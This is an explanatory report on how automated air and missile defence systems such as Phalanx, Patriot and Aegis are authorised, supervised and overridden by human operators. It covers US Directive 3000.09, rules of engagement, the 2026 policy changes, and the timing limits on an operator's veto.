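# Operator override and accountability when automated defensive systems exceed their authorisation

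## What is an automated defensive system, and when does it exceed its authorisation?

An automated defensive system is a weapon that protects a ship, base or city from air attack and uses computers for some or all of the steps from detecting an object to firing at it. Many have an automatic mode, in which the system selects and fires at targets by itself unless a person stops it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces American interest in automated air defence to the Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and explains the automatic mode as a way to cope with raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences with such a mode.

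The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the term operator-supervised autonomous weapon system for a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, but is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This definition covers a system's capabilities. Its permission to act at a given time depends on its authorisation limits, which specify what the system or its crew may engage, where, when, in which mode and with whose approval. Some of these limits are settings in the machine, but others exist only as orders to people, which do not restrain the machine unless someone enters them.

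### The main kinds of system

The smallest systems protect a single ship. Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed in 1980, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill by itself. Its computer checks whether an object is closing, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. These tests do not establish whose object it is. The current version adds an infrared sensor, and *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before engaging it.

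A Patriot battery defends an area with missiles that can engage aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. It consists of a radar, a control station where the crew sits, and several launchers. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) describes a crew in which one officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the radar tracks and fires the missile. A second pair sits one level up, at the battalion, so two crews may be involved in one shot. The Army manual *FM 44-100-2* gives the second pair's titles as tactical director and tactical director assistant, and describes a panel between their consoles that displays the status of every battery in the battalion.

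Aegis is the system that connects the weapons on US cruisers and destroyers. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar can track more than 100 targets at once. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists a close-in gun, a five-inch gun and vertical launchers for several types of missile among the equipment that Aegis connects. Normally, operators select the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception, according to Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025). Naval crews can also make many of their decisions beforehand. A Navy specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, uses "doctrine" to mean instructions that the crew enters into the combat system in advance to select and adjust its automated reactions.

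Drones have brought a more varied mix of defences, made up of guns, lasers and jammers. The guns are often older systems adapted to new uses. Phalanx can engage drones, and NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, reports that the Navy has adapted it for land defence against rockets and mortars and as a platform for lasers. A jammer disrupts the radio signals a drone depends on for control or navigation. Rule-makers have treated jammers more leniently because they fire nothing. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense named some forms of electronic attack as non-lethal force that an autonomous system could apply against objects. A jammer can still disable the wrong drone, but the immediate effects are usually easier to undo than those of a missile.

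### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army (2020) divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose an object appears on the radar of a Patriot battery protecting an air base.

The battalion normally sets the left and right limits of the sector in which each Patriot battery may engage, so human choices shape the process before the radar detects anything. Within that sector, the radar picks up an object and the computer links its successive positions into a track with a speed, height and heading. The object must then be classified and identified. Classification establishes what it is, such as a cruise missile or a fighter, and identification establishes whose it is. These judgements are easily confused, but a system can get one right and the other wrong, and each mistake needs a different fix.

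A person can contribute most at this point. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says operators should supply information and context that the radar does not provide, and apply the rules on what they may shoot. He draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Bertuccelli allows ten to sixty seconds for the check.

The computer then estimates the object's target and where and when it would strike, and a person or the system assigns a launcher to it. In one mode the system waits for an operator to approve the shot, while in another it launches without waiting. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight.

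Assessment is the last step, and the time it allows for reconsidering depends on how the battery fires. In the method the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew or the system checks the result of one missile before firing another. In a salvo, the battery fires two missiles almost together from different launchers, so nobody has a chance to reconsider between them.

### Modes, and what silence means

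In manual operation, a person decides at each step, and the computer displays information and does calculations. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement and waits for a person to approve it, while in automatic mode it proceeds without waiting for approval.

The last two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Semi-automatic mode follows a consent rule, under which the system fires only if a person approves. Automatic mode follows a veto rule, under which it fires unless a person objects. Bertuccelli uses the older labels "management by consent" and "management by exception", and describes the choice between them as a trade-off between speed and human thought. Anything that keeps the operator from responding, such as a second alarm or doubt, delays fire under a consent rule but lets it go ahead under a veto rule. To prevent the shot under a veto rule,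 the operator must override the system, which means taking an action that changes what it would otherwise do.

Calling a system "automatic" can mislead, because one function may be automatic and another not. Patriot has separate settings for identification, which can be automatic or manual, and for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic. A crew may therefore approve every shot but still rely on the computer to identify the target. Hawley also describes batteries in an automatic mode specific to ballistic missiles.

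Hawley complains that an operator has few points at which to influence the logic of an engagement in Patriot's automatic mode. The software's history helps explain why. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high tolerance of error made sense for that task. Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where mistakes about what an object is, or whose it is, are much more likely. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

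Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct human participation. The argument for letting the system fire unless an operator vetoes it therefore depends on the target. It is a good deal weaker for aircraft, because a mistake may kill a friendly crew and the operator more often has something to check.

### Who may order fire, and at what

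A mode setting controls the machine, while separate instructions govern the people who use it. Engagement authority is the power to order fire at a target. In US forces, the commander of the whole joint force holds this authority and may delegate it to an area air defence commander and on down, in some cases to a team with a short-range launcher. Patriot crews usually receive orders from above before they engage aircraft. Units that defend against rockets and small drones generally do not wait for orders, because the US Army judges those threats too urgent to allow time for requesting permission.

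Whoever holds the authority must use it within the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how forces may use force. One part of these rules is the weapons control status, which an air defence commander declares for a particular area and time, and which may apply to some weapons or types of aircraft and not to others. It has three levels:

| Status | What a unit may fire at |
|---|---|
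| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a higher commander's order |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only targets that meet the rules for identification as hostile |
| Weapons free | Anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly |

Tight and free differ in the identification they require. One of the main tools for identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a neutral aircraft may lack the code and a friendly one may have faulty equipment. Crews therefore combine IFF with other signs, such as whether an aircraft is keeping to an agreed route and height. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because of their distinctive trajectory.

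If an aircraft does not reply to an identification request and shows no sign of attacking, a battery may fire on it under weapons free but needs an order to do so under weapons hold. Weapons tight is less clear, because the Army lists the lack of a friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. Whether the orders in force permit firing then depends on the local command's criteria, which the crew at the console did not write.

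Consent and veto rules also operate between headquarters and crews. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralised control, it monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception. A third arrangement, called "autonomous operations", is unrelated to machine autonomy. It applies when a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, and the unit's commander then takes full responsibility for firing under the last instructions received.

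These two layers can contradict each other. If a battery is in automatic mode but its crew needs permission for every shot, the system will fire unless someone intervenes, even though the orders forbid firing without permission. The crew then has to prevent launches some other way. Hawley describes how Patriot units in the 2003 war in Iraq left their launchers on standby so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without launching. But returning a launcher to "ready" could then amount to an order to fire.

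### Four ways in which a shot can go wrong

People tend to say that an automated defensive system exceeded its authority when it fires at something it should not have. The official terms are little more precise. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against a person or object that commanders or operators did not intend to target, whatever the cause. It defines "failure" just as broadly, to include software errors, human error, jamming and decoys. Neither term covers a crew that disobeys its orders and hits its intended target. Four different events need to be distinguished, because different people are accountable for them.

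An automated defensive system can hit the wrong object without exceeding its authorisation. For example, a ship's gun in automatic mode, with its settings as the captain ordered, might destroy a friendly helicopter whose speed and course resemble those of a missile. In that case the limits were too wide or based on the wrong measurements, so an inquiry has to look at the people who chose the speed settings, sent the helicopter through that airspace, tested the gun and trained its crew.

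The operator is in an awkward position here, because under a veto rule failing to press a button can look like a decision. Work maintains that responsibility for the use of force can never pass to a machine. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, goes further and argues that human control over them has become effectively meaningless in some situations. Work's position can be compatible with the other two, because if an operator had no real means of knowing better, responsibility can remain with human beings and still belong mostly to people who were not at the console.

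A fault, by contrast, can carry a system outside its own settings. For example, a battery may fire into a sector that its crew had correctly closed, because a software error erased the boundary from the computer's memory. Suspicion then falls on those who made, tested or maintained the system or, if an enemy tampered with it, on whoever left it open to attack. The unit may still share the blame. Some work proposes requiring commanders to act once they have evidence that a system is not performing as expected, so they would be at fault if the boundary had already vanished twice in training and they had done nothing.

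Sometimes the system does exactly what its operators order, but they lack the authority to give the order. For example, a crew under weapons hold, with a working link to headquarters, might shoot down a drone bound for a fuel depot twenty kilometres away without asking permission. Responsibility then starts with the crew, and the shot is a breach even if the drone was hostile and the missile hit it. Had the drone been diving at the battery, the crew could have relied on unit self-defence, the commander's right to protect the unit against an attack or imminent attack, which the Army treats as part of all its rules of engagement. That right would not necessarily have covered the depot. The U.S. Air Force notes that self-defence may or may not extend to the defence of others, and leaves the point to special instructions. If those instructions were missing or unclear, headquarters bears some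 of the blame.

In the remaining case, the system exceeds its authorisation before it fires, because a commander has used it in a mode or place that nobody has approved. For example, a base commander who is short of defences against drones might borrow a gun approved only for use at sea and leave it in automatic mode beside a civilian runway. The crew has obeyed its orders and the gun works as designed. The commander is at fault, because US policy requires senior commanders to use such weapons only in ways consistent with their testing, training and approval, and because the Army holds that a commander may delegate authority but not responsibility. Crew members share the fault if they knew that the approval was missing. If the gun then fires on an airliner, the console will show correct settings and no malfunction, just as it would after an error within the authorised limits. An investigator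 would have to check the approval documents to learn that the gun should not have been there.

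## Who may let a system fire without human approval, and within what limits?

In the United States, the main rules on weapons that fire without human approval are in Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Department of Defense policy that also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the first version, from 2012, explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each shot. People inside and outside the Pentagon misunderstood that version. A former official from the office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to suspect the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the building believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

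### Human judgment and the bounds of an engagement

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require the judgement to be made at the moment of firing. A captain can therefore exercise judgement over the use of force by choosing a gun's speed settings and the hours during which it may run in automatic mode, without considering the particular object that the gun later hits.

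The standard is loose because a rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid automatic mode on a ship facing a dozen missiles at once, the situation that mode exists for. But this looseness also makes the standard hard to enforce, since almost any arrangement with a trained crew and adjustable settings can be said to meet it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

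Under a second requirement, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operators. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. For example, an interceptor chasing a drone towards the edge of its assigned sector would have to break off or obtain operator input before continuing the chase.

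This requirement is the closest the directive comes to a rule against exceeding an authorisation limit, but it has gaps. The software cannot check its actions against an order that nobody has entered as a setting. The requirement also helps little when a gun hits a friendly helicopter within the permitted area and time.

The directive also allows some risk of error. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing. It gives no figure for what is acceptable. It requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and further tests when the software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Without those further tests, an update could remove a sector boundary that held in the first trials, and nobody might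 notice.

### Who approves the weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

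In the first review, which covers the design and the plans, officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon would stay within its intended limits or stop, that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the input data that could cause failures.

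A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved. A working group advises the armed services on whether a given weapon needs one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review process in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) covers the notification of these waivers.

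Outsiders can seldom tell whether senior officials reviewed a weapon, exempted it or waived the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The public may therefore be unable to learn after an accident which of these happened.

### The exemption for defensive systems

Most of the systems that protect ships and bases can avoid senior review, because the directive exempts four kinds of use:

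| Exempt use | Permitted targets | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Targets that an operator has selected | No mode intended for autonomous operation |
| Local defence of bases with personnel, and of ships, aircraft or vehicles with people aboard | Materiel | Operator supervision; the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
| Defence of deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous | Materiel | Operator supervision |
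| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming | Materiel | Compliance with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons |

The second row covers a Phalanx gun or a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for ordinary decisions, and a saturation attack involves more objects than the defenders can deal with one by one. The exemption extends to networked defence, so the weapon need not be on the base it protects.

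"Materiel" means equipment, so the exemption does not cover a system that selects people as targets. A sentry gun that fired by itself at intruders climbing a fence would need senior review. But a crewed aircraft is also equipment, and the exemption does not require targets to be uncrewed. A system that kills the crew of a friendly aircraft can therefore still be exempt. The exemption also treats aircraft and ballistic missiles alike, although the case for a veto rule is weaker when the target is an aircraft.

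The second row also requires the base to have personnel, so it would not cover an automatic gun guarding an unattended pumping station against drones, even if the station were vital and the gun identical to one protecting a barracks. The third row omits the second row's requirement of a time-critical or saturation attack. On the wording alone, an automatic weapon therefore has more latitude when defending a crewless boat than when defending a ship with 300 sailors aboard, and the directive gives no reason for this.

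The first row depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An officer who approves fire at eight drones now approaching from the north has selected a group, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If the officer instead approves fire at any drone of that model for the next hour, the weapon is choosing its own targets. A weapon that is technically able to choose targets can still count as semi-autonomous if it has no mode intended for that purpose. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions.

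Exempt systems still have to meet the general standard of human judgment, pass tests and undergo legal review. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why the intended use qualifies for an exemption.

The exemption depends on how a weapon is used, so the same gun can be exempt in one place and not in another. The directive therefore makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who command US forces in a region or for a particular function, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies these weapons outside the exempt uses without specific approval from the senior officials. Commanders must also use each weapon only as tested and approved. A commander who uses a naval gun to defend an occupied base may stay within the exempt uses, because the exemption covers such bases, but breach the testing duty if nobody has tested the gun on land. Setting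 the gun to fire by itself at boats that were not attacking would breach both duties.

### Automated cyber defence

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that he believed the exclusion went back to 2012. He said several other policies governed cyber systems and the department had seen no need to include them in this one. A program that automatically disables the server an attack is coming from is therefore exempt from the directive's requirement to stop or ask, and from its senior review.

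The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI adopted by US military and intelligence agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is weaker than requiring human approval before firing, because the correction can come after the damage. The requirement also does not cover automated defences that use no AI. The memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days.

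The dividing line may cause trouble for drone defence. Jamming a drone's radio link is non-kinetic force, to which the directive applies. Sending the drone false commands to take control of it looks more like a cyber operation, but the directive's glossary does not define "cyberspace capabilities", so officials have some room to decide which rules apply.

### How permission reaches the crew

Approval under the directive allows a weapon to be in service for a certain use, but does not determine who may switch it to automatic mode on a given occasion. The directive names no rank for that decision. It requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders settle the rest through the chain of command.

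Suppose a destroyer is escorting merchant ships. The rules of engagement allow US forces in the region to fire at attacking missiles and hostile aircraft. The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status and the criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile, then gives the captains authority to engage missiles but keeps the authority to engage aircraft. The captain permits the watch officer to put the close-in gun into automatic mode if missiles approach, but the gun may fire only on one side of the ship, because the destroyer's helicopter is flying on the other.

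Nobody in this chain can pass on more authority than they have received. The captain may add limits, as with the helicopter, but cannot authorise the watch officer to engage aircraft. That restriction is hard to apply to the gun because it selects targets by speed and course, while the captain's authority depends on whether the target is a missile or an aircraft. A fast jet on a threatening course could meet the gun's criteria even though the captain has no authority to fire at it. To keep the gun within the delegated authority, the captain would have to raise the minimum speed, narrow the sector or require approval for each shot, and any of these could let a missile through.

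Delegation also changes when the officer makes the decision. Under a consent rule, the watch officer authorises each shot as it comes. In automatic mode, the officer makes most of the decision when switching the gun over, before knowing what will appear. A law professor interviewed by KTVZ about autonomous systems said that whoever puts one into operation needs a level of confidence that it will stay within the law of targeting. At sea, that confidence comes largely from tests that other people conducted. The directive therefore requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained in the system, its doctrine and the rules of engagement they are likely to work under, and to ensure that commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions.

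### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts the Pentagon's dispute a few months earlier with the AI company Anthropic over safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum ordered the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, with a review every year after that.

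The 90 days ended on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner that week, still treated the update as forthcoming. By early December the department did not appear to have published an update. It may have issued one without making it public, but the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

The content of the new version is open to argument because the White House memorandum sets two goals that may conflict. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and it says the updated directive should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Senior review could count as a barrier or as a protection of that chain. The memorandum's "Accountability" paragraph makes commanders at every level answerable, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance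 and civil liberties, and it does not address who answers for a mistaken shot. Another provision aims to prevent companies from disabling or degrading AI systems on which US forces depend, which would leave the power to switch such systems off with the government.

The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, and that an adversary might provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked how the department was protecting allies, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. His concern is especially relevant to air defence, because allied aircraft share the sky with the targets.

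Some proposals would widen the directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to mission planning, which the analyst Bryan Clark called a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself be treated as a weapon system. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so officials could regard a separate program that merges radar pictures from several batteries and recommends targets to their crews as outside the policy, even if the crews accept nearly all of its recommendations.

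#### Targeting doctrine

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the department approved a new version in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the service has incorporated updates from the joint publication on targeting into its own doctrine. The evidence for the wording is weaker. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and presents it as a departure from systems with a human in the loop.

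If the quotation is accurate, the arrangement it describes would be less new in air defence than elsewhere. Phalanx has long been able to start an engagement while a sailor watches, though it uses fixed tests of speed and course. Using the same arrangement to attack targets that pose no immediate threat would be a larger change, where lack of time is a weaker reason for firing without human approval. Such attacks would fall outside the defensive exemption, and new doctrine cannot substitute for the senior approval that the directive requires.

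#### Counter-drone guidance

Changes to drone defence have so far concerned the people who review equipment more than the people who fire it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to speed up safety reviews, access to radio frequencies and the approval of software for military networks. For tested systems, he wanted software approval to take days or weeks instead of months. A corrected version followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's drone defences. The correction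 was mostly bureaucratic, removing references to a deputy general counsel and sending completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead.

As Vincent describes them, neither version changes who may order fire. But they could affect the limits on a crew, because a reviewer who refuses a request is now recorded as having created a risk. Vincent mentions no equivalent record for an approval that turns out badly. A reviewer who doubts that an automatic gun is safe near a civilian airport therefore has a new reason to approve it anyway. The task force's spokesman did tell Vincent that drone defence requires the right training, policies and permissions as well as hardware, and that the aim was to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations.

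A further reorganisation may add another commander to the chain. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on preparations for a command that Hegseth proposed in September, and a measure in Congress would establish a combatant command for autonomous and robotic systems. Its commander would have the same duty as other combatant commanders to keep defensive weapons within their exempt uses.

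### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

America's allies describe the human role in different terms, three of which are compared by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The November 2024 version of the United Kingdom's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO refers to appropriate levels of "judgment and care".

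Taken literally, oversight means that somebody keeps watching, whereas a captain can exercise judgement by choosing the settings and then leave. The difference is smaller for defensive weapons, because the American exemption requires operator supervision anyway. All three formulas also rely on the word "appropriate", and none of them fixes how long an operator must have to intervene or how much the operator must know about the target. The Cove describes them as three policies resting on one legal foundation. A British and an American officer who put similar guns into automatic mode would therefore have much the same duties under the law of armed conflict, even though their ministries describe the human role differently.

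No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An expert group there has worked under a mandate to formulate elements of an international instrument, which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

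The effect of any such instrument on air and missile defence will depend largely on whether its drafters include an exemption like the American one and how they word it. If the exemption allows automatic fire at "materiel" without further qualification, crewed aircraft will be among the permitted targets. Limiting it to missiles and uncrewed aircraft would in principle protect pilots and passengers better, but a defensive system would then have to tell a drone from a small crewed aircraft before it fired.

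## How can an operator stop an engagement, and is there time to do it?

The American exemption for defensive weapons depends on operator supervision, which is of little use unless the operator can stop a shot. To do so, the operator needs a control that works at the right stage of the engagement, and enough time and understanding to use it.

### Ways to intervene

The U.S. Army controls individual engagements through fire control orders, which a headquarters or a unit's own fire control crew gives by voice or data link. The definitions of these orders don't specify a minimum rank for giving them. Three of the orders (engage hold, hold fire and cease fire) stop fire in different ways, and the people at the console have further options.

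| Action | Who can order or take it | What it stops | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing from automatic to semi-automatic mode | The crew or a commander above it | Later launches without approval | After launch |
| Engage hold | A headquarters or the fire control crew | Automatic fire at one target | After launch, because the missile continues |
| Hold fire | A headquarters, an operator or the system itself | Firing and, if technically possible, missiles in flight | When nothing can stop the missile before it hits |
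| Cease fire, also called cease engagement | A headquarters, an operator or the system itself | Further shots at one target | After launch, because the missile continues |
| Breaking off an engagement | The operator, or the system if it cannot stay within its limits | The firing sequence in progress | After the last shot has left |
| Destroying the interceptor | The operator | One missile in flight | At the moment of interception |

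Changing mode is the least selective way to stop an engagement. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", so a crew that leaves it because of one doubtful aircraft also gives up automatic fire at any missile that arrives in the same minute. Commanders can also restrict where a unit fires. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.7* (2016) forbids air defence units from firing outside a missile engagement zone, a volume of airspace assigned to their weapons, unless the rules of engagement allow it or they are defending themselves. Closing a zone, like other orders, restrains a battery in automatic mode only after someone enters the change into the system.

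Engage hold is more precise because it removes one target from the automatic queue and leaves the system free to fire at the rest. It exists only on Patriot and THAAD, a system for stopping longer-range ballistic missiles. The Army mainly uses it to prevent a second automatic shot at a target while the first engagement is under way, but it would also suit an aircraft that the crew is still trying to identify. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for display symbols, specifies the label "EH" for a target under engage hold.

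"Hold fire" is an emergency order, mainly for protecting friendly and neutral aircraft. It requires the unit to prevent missiles already in flight from hitting, if it can. "Cease fire" lets those missiles continue, because its usual purpose is to keep two weapon systems from engaging the same target. An officer who recognises a friendly aircraft just after launch therefore needs to order "hold fire", and calling "cease fire" by mistake could kill the pilot.

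Under a veto rule, the operator overrides the system mainly by breaking off the engagement before the weapon fires. With a gun, the operator can also cut the burst short, but Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes two seconds to react will have let it fire 150 rounds.

The last resort is to destroy the interceptor in flight. A Patriot operator can do this, but has to recognise the mistake within seconds and may be wrong about where the interceptor is heading. Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target, and Hawley believes that in 2003 one of these seekers searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and locked onto a US Navy jet.

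### Why stopping takes less authority than starting

A crew that needs permission to fire does not normally need permission to wait, because a mistaken shot cannot be undone, while a crew that pauses by mistake can often still fire a few seconds later. This matters because the first person to notice a friendly aircraft may be a junior operator with no authority to order a shot. The law of armed conflict also imposes a duty to cancel certain attacks.

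This reasoning is weaker when there are no seconds to spare. If a ballistic missile is about to pass the last point at which it can be intercepted, a pause may be as irreversible as a shot. The U.S. Army holds commanders accountable for what fails to happen in their command as well as for what happens, and requires commanders at every level to protect their forces against air attack. Unlike its rules on firing, which favour restraint, its rule on air raid warnings lets a subordinate commander declare a higher state of warning than the superior has set, but not a lower one. A needless warning does much less harm than a missing one, which could lead to deaths.

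A headquarters may also have the authority to stop a shot but be too far away to do so in time. Orders from the commander who holds engagement authority pass through an Army fire control officer at that commander's headquarters and then down to the battery, and each relay takes time. Guns that defend against rockets generally do not wait for orders from above, and a stop order from headquarters would usually arrive after the engagement. In 2003, the Air Force required Patriot units to get approval from a headquarters for every shot, which Hawley judged impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time.

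### When contact is lost

A battery can lose contact with its headquarters, or an operator can lose contact with the weapon. Under the U.S. Army's rule on "autonomous operations", a unit's commander takes over responsibility for firing only when voice, data link and text chat with headquarters have all failed. To make that less likely, units plan up to four means of communication in order of preference. In a good plan, the backups do not depend on the first.

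The rule makes the unit's commander answerable for holding fire as well as for firing, but it does not require the crew to change the weapon's mode. A battery in automatic mode can therefore keep firing after the link to headquarters breaks, when nobody above it can object. Under decentralised control, the crew may proceed unless headquarters objects, so a crew that has not noticed the broken link may mistake silence for agreement.

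The last orders received also become more important, because nobody can update them. A unit left under weapons free, for example, might fire at a friendly flight that took off after the link broke. Broken links are a known problem for Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, lists loss of network connectivity among the conditions that invite friendly fire and that were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test after the Iraq invasion. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.)

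The Pentagon directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for operator input if it cannot complete an engagement as intended. If the weapon has lost contact with its operator, it cannot ask for input, so it has to end the engagement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) classifies the directive's requirement as direct control, in which a person can intervene in the machine's decisions, and contrasts it with indirect control, which relies on confidence in how the system will perform.

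The requirement does not make a weapon stop firing if it is still working within its settings, so what happens when the link fails depends on the weapon's design. If it stops firing, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. If it keeps firing, nobody can veto the next shot, and the weapon hardly meets the condition for its exemption from senior review, which is that an operator supervises it.

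### How many seconds remain: an illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. Because the earth is curved, the radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. With the usual allowance for the bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, that happens about 27.6 kilometres away (4.12 × (√20 + √5), with heights in metres). The system needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before the missile would hit the ship.

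| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time to establish a track | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Latest launch before impact | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time left for a human decision | 67 seconds | 6 seconds |

Bertuccelli allows ten to sixty seconds for a human check, which fits the time in the first column but not the six seconds in the second. In six seconds the operator would have to notice the track, understand it, decide and press a button. If the operator took seven, a consent rule would leave the ship undefended and a veto rule would let the system fire.

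Better equipment adds only a little time. Raising the radar to 40 metres extends the horizon to about 35 kilometres and leaves 14 seconds against the fast missile instead of 6. The slower missile can also be difficult if several arrive together. If one operator has to check eight of them in 67 seconds, that leaves about 8 seconds for each.

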